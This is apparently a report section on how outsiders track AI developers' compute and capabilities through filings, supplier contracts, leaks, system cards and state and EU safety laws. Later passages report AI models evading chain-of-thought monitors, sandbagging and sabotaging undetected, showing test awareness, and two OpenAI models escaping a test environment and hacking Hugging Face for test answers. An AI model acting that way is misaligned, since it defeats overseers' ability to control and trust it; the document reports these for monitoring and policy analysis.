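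If both trends continued for three years, a dollar would buy 2.2 times as much computing, and each operation would achieve about 23 times as much. A constant training budget would then achieve about 50 times as much. Monitors can follow much of the improvement in chips through published specifications and prices, but developers increasingly keep their training methods secret, and improvements in those methods do not appear in their accounts. As training methods improved, a cap fixed in H100e or in operations would allow more capable models every year unless governments kept lowering it.

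## What suppliers, customers, investors and the press reveal

Suppliers, customers, landlords, lenders and investors may have to disclose their dealings with an AI developer, even one that files nothing itself, if those dealings are large enough to matter to their own shareholders. In May 2026, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed what Anthropic was paying it for computing capacity, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus.

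### The SpaceX and Anthropic contract

Anthropic announced its deal with SpaceX on 6 May. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' documents, notes that Anthropic disclosed the size of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, but not the deal's price, length or cancellation rights. SpaceX disclosed all three on 20 May, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. It also said there that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. No securities rule specifically requires a company to say where it is training a model, so monitors were lucky to learn this.

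| | SpaceX's prospectus (May and June 2026) | Anthropic's prospectus (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion, with a lower fee in May and June | About $3.1 billion once all the capacity arrives, expected in December |
| Term | Until May 2029 | Into 2029 |
| Total | $44 billion to $46 billion, calculated from the monthly price | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Cancellation | By either side at 90 days' notice, after the first three months | By either side at 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
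| Left out | The size of the lower fee | The fees before full delivery and the exact end date |

The total was much larger than the sum Anthropic had to pay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year figure in its headline, but under the June terms Anthropic could have left the deal after about six months, having paid at most $7.5 billion. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called the deal a 180-day lease.

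SpaceX described the agreements without publishing them. When the SEC's staff asked whether it had considered filing the full text, SpaceX replied that its business did not depend on the agreements, because either side could leave at short notice and other customers would rent the chips. That answer looks weaker now, because a single customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

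SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, put the capacity at about 325,000 chips across both sites, which allows a better estimate of the price. If the extra 105,000 or so are GB200s, the total is about 540,000 H100e, and $1.25 billion a month is roughly $3.20 per H100e-hour. That is about half the ceiling calculated earlier from Colossus 1 alone. At that price, the $20 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on short-term compute would buy about 0.7 million H100e, compared with the 0.5 million estimated earlier from Google's deal with SpaceX.

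The published terms don't show how Anthropic uses the chips. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that they would mostly serve Claude subscribers, which is inference rather than training, but outsiders can't check this from the deal's price and length.

They also learned of the enlargement from Anthropic, not SpaceX. According to Cape Fear Advisors, no SpaceX filing between the June prospectus and the end of October named Anthropic. SpaceX's quarterly reports refer to a "Customer B", which accounted for 19.5 per cent of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5 per cent, or about $5.03 billion, in the third. A reader could see that revenue from one customer was growing quickly, but not who the customer was or that its contract had changed.

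Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic. Four days later Anthropic disclosed that it had used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out how close the two sums are, but relies on Bloomberg for the identification because neither company names the other. The match is strong evidence but not conclusive, since Anthropic may have had other short-term suppliers. It also comes closer to verification than anything Anthropic could publish alone, because SpaceX has reason to report high revenue and Anthropic low costs. If either had misstated the sum, the figures would probably not have matched.

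### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has published no accounts, but Microsoft owns a large minority stake in it and uses the equity method, which means recording a share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI when it published the results, so reporters divided one by the other:

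OpenAI's loss = Microsoft's share of the loss ÷ Microsoft's stake = $3.1 billion ÷ 0.27 = $11.5 billion

Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* puts OpenAI's quarterly loss at $11.5 billion, and heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* puts it at up to $12.1 billion. The loss Microsoft recorded on its OpenAI investment was about six times the figure for a year earlier, and an analyst asked on the earnings call whether anything besides OpenAI's losses had contributed to the increase. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, replied that the increase came entirely from OpenAI's losses, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*.

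The calculation has two faults. First, it uses an after-tax figure, $3.1 billion, where it needs Microsoft's pre-tax share of the loss. Microsoft later reported a gain on OpenAI of $5.9 billion before tax and about $4.5 billion after tax for the nine months to March 2026, a reduction of 24 per cent. At the same rate, the September-quarter loss would be about $4.1 billion before tax. Second, it uses a stake of 27 per cent, which Microsoft held only after OpenAI reorganised its ownership at the end of October 2025. During the quarter, the stake was about 32.5 per cent.

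| Microsoft's loss | Stake | OpenAI's implied loss |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | 27% | $11.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | 27% | About $15 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | 32.5% | About $12.5 billion |

The last row is the best estimate. The popular figure is close to it because its two errors nearly cancel out. Even the best estimate assumes that Microsoft bore losses in proportion to its stake, but its contract with OpenAI may have divided them differently. Microsoft can also record such results up to three months late.

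A net loss is a poor guide to spending. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing financial instruments that cost the company more as its value rises. Its operating loss was $693 million. An estimate of Anthropic's spending based on an investor's share of the net loss would therefore have been far off.

Microsoft used to disclose less. For the year to June 2025, it reported $4.7 billion of "other" expense without itemising it, which Tom's Hardware complained about in *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. Microsoft has since stated that OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.6 billion that year. That is about $4.8 billion before tax, so OpenAI probably accounted for almost all of the "other" expense.

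### Why the division no longer works

| Quarter ending | Effect of OpenAI on Microsoft's net income |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Loss of $3.1 billion |
| December 2025 | Gain of $7.6 billion |
| March 2026 | Loss of $14 million |
| June 2026 | Gain of $480 million |
| September 2026 | Gain of $207 million |

Dividing the June 2026 gain by 27 per cent would suggest that OpenAI made a profit of $1.8 billion that quarter. The same calculation for the December gain would imply a profit of $28 billion, but that gain came mainly from the reorganisation. As om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) explains, Microsoft's percentage stake fell while OpenAI's value rose faster, and Microsoft recorded the difference as a gain.

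The later figures are unusable for another reason. Microsoft said in its report for March 2026 that it calculates its share by a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. It works out how much it would receive if OpenAI closed and distributed its net assets at their value in the accounts, then records the change in that amount.

In an invented example, OpenAI has net assets of $50 billion, of which Microsoft would receive 27 per cent, or $13.5 billion. OpenAI then loses $10 billion and raises $40 billion from new investors, leaving $80 billion. The new shares reduce Microsoft's portion to 25 per cent, so it would now receive $20 billion. Microsoft would record a gain of $6.5 billion for a quarter in which OpenAI lost $10 billion. The real calculation also depends on which investors OpenAI would have to repay first. Without the repayment order and OpenAI's balance sheet, outsiders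 can't calculate OpenAI's loss from what Microsoft reports.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is now a better source than its share of OpenAI's results. This revenue was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to the annual report cited in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in the next quarterly filing that revenue from OpenAI had reached $10 billion for the quarter, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. The $10 billion was two thirds above the average for the previous four quarters.

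The $24.1 billion includes payments for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, and the $10 billion presumably does too. Under the companies' current agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed cap. om.co puts OpenAI's revenue in spring 2026 at roughly $25 billion a year, so Microsoft's share would have been about $1.25 billion a quarter. Even if OpenAI's revenue had doubled by the autumn, around $7.5 billion of the $10 billion would be left for cloud services. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 1.7 million H100e for the quarter, roughly the capacity that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. The price is a guess, and at $1.50 the estimate rises to 2.3 million. But the estimate uses a figure from Microsoft's filings, so it can be updated if Microsoft keeps reporting that figure.

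A supplier may not have to disclose how much of its revenue comes from an AI developer. American accounting rules require a company to report when a customer provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Microsoft correctly said in its annual report that no customer had passed 10 per cent, as OpenAI accounted for about 7 per cent. At a company with Microsoft's revenue, a developer would have to spend $33 billion a year to reach the threshold.

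### What other investors' accounts add

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and have reported large gains on them. Amazon's pre-tax gain for the first quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to om.co, and Alphabet reported $36.8 billion of gains on all its shareholdings. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the results it published in July 2026. These figures reflect what new investors paid for Anthropic's shares, and readers can learn almost nothing from them about how much compute the company had or what it was training.

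The conditions attached to an investment can help outsiders track a developer's computing capacity. Zinner reports that Amazon agreed in April to provide Anthropic with up to a further $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion that become available as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. If either company later reports that Anthropic has drawn an instalment, outsiders will know that Anthropic reached a milestone. Google's offer of up to $20 billion more depends partly on revenue targets, so a payment under it would be weaker evidence about compute.

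om.co compares these arrangements to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when the equipment maker Lucent lent its customers money to buy its products. The loans supported Lucent's reported sales until the customers failed, and it then had to write off billions. AI suppliers mostly buy shares instead of making loans, but the risk for forecasts is similar. If investors stopped supporting the developers, suppliers' sales could fall and much of the capacity in their contracts might never come into use.

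### Specialist cloud companies, landlords and lenders

Small suppliers can reveal more than large ones, because one AI contract may make up most of their business. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed in its March 2025 prospectus that Microsoft had provided 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024. It also disclosed a contract under which OpenAI would pay up to $11.9 billion by October 2030. Two expansions had raised the total to $22.4 billion by September 2025. CoreWeave's investors needed to know about a contract of that size, which would be easy to overlook in Microsoft's accounts.

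Landlords often state how much power a building will supply, so monitors can estimate its computing capacity without guessing a chip price. In December 2025 Hut 8, a bitcoin-mining company that also develops data centres, announced a 15-year lease worth $7.0 billion for 245 megawatts of computing equipment in Louisiana. The tenant was the cloud company Fluidstack, the capacity was for Anthropic, and Google guaranteed the rent. At the average efficiency that Epoch estimates for Nvidia chips and TPUs in 2025, the site could run about 240,000 H100e, or more with newer chips. Microsoft, by comparison, reported a single total of $329.1 billion for leases, primarily for data centres, that had not yet begun in June 2026. Landlords' filings can help monitors divide such totals by site.

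Lenders want to know who will pay them back, so loan documents may link specific chips to a specific developer. In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion to buy equipment for its OpenAI contract, and said so publicly. Many data-centre bonds, however, are sold only to large investors, and the borrower doesn't have to publish a prospectus. The public depends on credit-rating agencies' summaries of these deals or on reporters who obtain the documents.

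A developer's filing can also reveal weaknesses in its suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors found in Anthropic's amended prospectus that $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda will end if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. These terms matter more when financing is hard to get, and EconoTimes notes that shares in three specialist cloud companies, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by more than 30 per cent in October 2026. Contracts that depend on a supplier's ability to borrow are therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's future capacity.

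### Unnamed customers

Companies can often describe a customer without naming it. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which uses the same phrase about itself. The identification is convincing but of little use, because Nvidia didn't say how much revenue it meant, so a reader can't tell whether it was even 10 per cent of the total.

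Guesses based on less distinctive clues can be wrong. In September 2025 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said on an earnings call that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI equipment. Many analysts and reporters assumed it was OpenAI, which was designing a chip with Broadcom. A Broadcom executive denied this in October. On the next earnings call, in December, Tan said the customer was Anthropic, which had ordered racks of Google's TPUs and had since ordered another $11 billion of them.

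For three months, anyone who accepted the common guess that the buyer was OpenAI would have credited the wrong developer with a very large stock of chips. The guess was reasonable because OpenAI was known to be working with Broadcom, but it was based on that relationship and not on a matching sum. The evidence on SpaceX's Customer B is better because a reporter's identification and the buyer's own figure agree.

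### Leaked figures and later filings

A private company that wants to raise money has to show its finances to potential investors. It sends them accounts, forecasts and presentations, usually under a confidentiality agreement. So many people at funds and banks see these that some of the documents reach reporters. The source may disapprove of the company or want to influence a deal. Companies also leak favourable numbers themselves. Readers rarely know who leaked the information or why, or whether the reporter saw a whole document or one page.

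Some leaked figures have turned out to be very accurate. In June 2026 Augment collected what was publicly known about Anthropic, including reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter. The filings later showed revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half, and the increase between the second and third quarters implies about $11.56 billion for the second quarter. That leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter, so the reported figure was about 1 per cent too high. Augment's figure for the loan behind Anthropic's TPUs was about 4 per cent above the final sum.

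Augment also mentioned a forecast that Anthropic would make its first operating profit in the second quarter. Anthropic's half-year operating loss of $693 million doesn't rule this out, because the first quarter's loss could have been larger. By Anthropic's adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs, it had a margin of 19 per cent in the second quarter.

The reported $200 billion commitment to Google is harder to judge. Spread evenly over its five years, it would be $40 billion a year, but the minimum in the October prospectus works out at roughly $16 billion a year. The TPU capacity due from 2028 could explain the gap. Five years of the minimum would cost about $79 billion, and the low end of Anthropic's estimate for the TPUs is $125 billion. Together they come to $204 billion.

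The leaked figure may therefore have combined the two, in which case it was a fair estimate of expected spending but overstated what Anthropic had to pay. The close match could also be a coincidence, since Anthropic did not state Google's share of the TPU capacity and the payments may be uneven. A monitor should treat only the filed minimum as certain, and the $200 billion as a sign that Anthropic might spend much more.

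Leaked drafts can reveal what a company decided to remove. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier version of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. The article concludes that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month, which is almost certainly wrong. A megawatt powers about 480 GB200 chips, which would cost $16 million to $20 million at Epoch's estimated prices, so the deleted figure is very unlikely to include them. It still suggests how cheaply SpaceX can put up the buildings and power equipment.

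Reporters also misread public documents. After Microsoft's results in July 2026, IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026) reported a write-down of about $600 million on OpenAI. Microsoft had actually recorded a gain of $480 million after tax, which works out to about $630 million before tax. Microsoft subtracts this gain when calculating its adjusted profit, so its table shows the gain in brackets, which usually mark a negative number. IT之家 probably misread the brackets as a loss.

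OpenAI is the hardest case because it has no public filing that could settle a dispute. In April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets, and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was worried about paying for future computing contracts. Friar and Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the report "ridiculous" and said they agreed on buying as much compute as possible. om.co notes that they did not say whether OpenAI could afford it. Outsiders also disagree about how much OpenAI has promised to pay. om.co quotes an estimate from the research firm PitchBook of more than $1.15 trillion for Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon alone, while AIStockWire's later count of signed contracts came to $730.4 billion for all suppliers.

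## Model documentation and safety reports

Accounts and contracts can show roughly how much compute a developer has, but very little about what its models can do. Developers describe their models' capabilities in separate documents, which they write mainly for customers, researchers and regulators. Companies used to publish these documents voluntarily, but since 2025 the EU and several American states have made parts of them compulsory.

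### System cards, safety frameworks and transparency reports

A system card is a developer's report on one model or a small family of models. It describes the tests the developer ran, the results, and the safeguards it added. Google calls its version a model card.

A safety framework is a developer's policy for all of its models. It lists the dangers the developer will test for, sets capability thresholds, and commits the developer to safeguards once a model crosses one. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical.

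California law requires developers to publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model. A developer can meet this requirement by including the same information in its system card.

| Document | Main readers | When it appears | If it is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Customers, researchers, journalists | With a new model | Often no penalty, unless it doubles as a legal report |
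| Safety framework | Regulators, researchers | Once, then after each revision | Fines in some places, including for breaking it |
| Transparency report | Regulators, the public | By the day of release | Fines |
| Securities filing | Investors | Every quarter and after certain events | SEC penalties, shareholder lawsuits, sometimes prosecution |

Developers publish system cards when they release models, whereas a listed developer has to file reports even in a quarter when it releases nothing. Someone monitoring a limit on training would therefore get the card after the training run had finished, often months after it began. Nobody has to audit a card before it comes out, and readers misled by a card usually can't sue, though investors can sue over a false filing.

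### What OpenAI's latest cards report

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the same day it released the model. Its main finding was that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting stored copies of the model, isolating it more strictly, and monitoring its work with a system that alerts staff who can stop it.

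The card includes many test results, some of them on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, up from 96.23 per cent, so the share that succeeded fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

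Test results like these are much better for comparing models within one card than for tracking progress over a year. OpenAI warns that it keeps changing its tests and grading, so scores generally aren't comparable across cards. The error rates on one of its main safety tests also don't reflect ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around prompts that its existing models handled badly.

For people tracking AI development, the most useful parts of the card are probably those where OpenAI reports problems with its own methods. Developers check models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes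 commit sabotage, without being detected. These findings are more credible than the card's favorable ones because OpenAI had a commercial reason to leave them out.

The next card followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out two changes for the worse: GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Its scores on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend, were similar to GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz takes these findings as evidence that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The findings are a good reason to trust the scores less, but they don't establish whether the model's behaviour outside tests got better or worse.

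Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI edited the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in September, correcting health results that came from a misconfigured test, removing a chart, and adding a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. OpenAI lists these edits at the top of the card, which is good practice. Anyone who plans to hold a developer to what its card says should still save a copy on the day it is published.

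### Anthropic's and Google's cards

Anthropic's cards tend to be longer than OpenAI's. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz calls an OpenAI card from earlier in 2026 a light read by his standards and complains that it lacks a lot of what Anthropic includes.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model's output included a stated suspicion of being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one set of automated checks. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the activity inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is much stronger evidence than a count of remarks about tests, since it indicates that awareness of being tested was making the results look better. But the experiment requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders couldn't have done it and can't easily repeat it.

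Google splits this material between documents, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it published a short model card and a separate report on the dangers covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. It has also published model documentation late. Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. No American law set a deadline at the time.

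### What the cards leave out

The section on data and training in the GPT-6 Astra card is a few sentences long. OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered the data partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. There is no figure for training compute, chip count, length of the training run or model size, and no list of data sources. OpenAI published the size and training compute of GPT-3 in 2020, but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

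This card would therefore be almost no help in checking compliance with an agreement that capped the compute in a training run. It shows that Astra is very good at hacking, but not whether training it took more operations than the cap allowed.

These omissions are common across the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 items they disclose about their main model. The items cover what went into the model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, gave 13 companies an average of 40 points. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The scores fall into three groups, at around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford University, 2025), with OpenAI,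 Anthropic and Google in the middle group.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and what effects this has. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into a model, including data and compute, presumably because business customers ask where the data came from.

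The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original items and that it also added companies. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is large enough that it probably also reflects a real change.

The index also measures only openness, so a company gets the point for describing a safety practice even if the practice is poor. IBM's score of 95 is of limited use to a monitor because IBM doesn't build frontier models.

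### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Reaching that threshold would take about 80 million H100-hours at 35 per cent utilisation and cost about $160 million at $2 an hour. The main duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, so a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model above the threshold without being subject to them.

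A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

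Developers give some information only to the state. They report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 21 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the roughly $25 billion a year that om.co estimated for spring 2026.

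SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists the provisions that the legislature dropped, including annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties based on the cost of the compute. Two of these provisions have since reappeared in other states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws, all of which combine safety frameworks with incident reports.

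New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and includes the 72-hour deadline. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and register with the state, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has brought back the audits in SB 315, which also starts in January 2027 and is otherwise similar to the other two laws. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. The audits would be more useful to a monitor than another published framework, because someone outside the company would have done the checking.

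### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Every developer that sells such a model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, although developers have until August 2027 to do this for models released before August 2025. The official template covers the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and whether the developer used customers' data or text from other models. Developers report the amount of data only in broad bands, and the highest band for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Nearly every frontier model is probably in that band, so the summary is much more useful to copyright owners than to anyone estimating compute.

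Developers must also keep technical documentation of the model's size, training compute and energy use, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The office can therefore obtain the figures missing from system cards, which are not public.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, have extra duties. They can meet these by signing a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries when these would help assess or reduce risk.

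OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both its Californian framework and the public summary of its European one. In it, OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer.

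| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework | Training-data summary, and sometimes summaries of the framework and model report |
| Government only | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports | Full framework and model reports, incident reports, and compute and size on request |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
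| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

On revenue of $25 billion, OpenAI could face an EU fine of $750 million. Of the rules in the table, only the European ones carry penalties large enough for investors to care about.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best check an outsider can make from documents alone is to compare what a developer promised in its framework with what it later reported about a model. A mismatch used to be only an embarrassment for the company, but under SB 53 it can be grounds for accusing the company of breaking the law.

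The first test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, because it had no definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, then compared the card with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, for models with High cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

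OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The reply has two weaknesses. OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the card for the model whose compliance was in doubt, instead of amending the framework beforehand. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. But if the rule did depend on autonomy, outsiders had no proof that the model met that condition.

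The Midas Project found the apparent conflict in a few days, using two public documents. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, ten months after the finding, no ruling or fine had become public, so nobody outside OpenAI and the state knew whether the conflict was a violation.

The case also exposes a gap in the law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group, had objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable, describing a division of labour in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies verify the claims. But they think California needs to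 strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. So far the public record fits ARI's account better, since a non-profit group did the checking and the state has announced nothing.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time over the framework it had published in May. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group counted at least three violations during the year. The framework describes four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three tiers of risk for each danger except harmful manipulation, and the group argued that OpenAI should have published an assessment of each new model against these tiers. The cards for OpenAI's next three major releases, up to GPT-6 Astra, did not give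 any tiers.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework, which it did use in those cards, as the foundation of its approach.

Judging by the text of the two frameworks, the complaint is strong for loss of control and weaker for cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Tier 3 for cyber offence has nearly the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader of the Astra card can work out the missing tier. OpenAI had no tier to report for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach exploratory. Loss of control has three tiers, but the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. A model is in Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI reported that Astra could "sometimes" evade its monitors, so a reader cannot tell whether the model is in Tier 1 or Tier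 2.

OpenAI may also have a defence, because it promised in its framework to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". SB 53 makes developers follow rules they write themselves, and vague rules are harder to break. If prosecutors start to enforce precise promises, companies will have a reason to make fewer of them. An agreement could avoid this by setting the thresholds itself and requiring every developer to report against them.

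### Models that never get a card

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown security flaw, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable model with no public model card.

Outsiders could still compare the incident with OpenAI's promises. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. At that threshold, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also revived the February complaint, arguing that these models clearly had long-range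 autonomy. The incident is good evidence about the two models involved, but both were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI wouldn't tell Nolan whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. In August it said that Astra, then unreleased, had reached it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. This partial pause may have fallen short of the halt OpenAI had promised, or OpenAI may already have specified the safeguards by then. The public documents don't include enough dates to tell which.

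All this depended on OpenAI choosing to disclose the hack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the hack fell outside SB 53. In most cases, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, considers the narrower law a mistake.

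OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to go further than the bill and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might protect the public but also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

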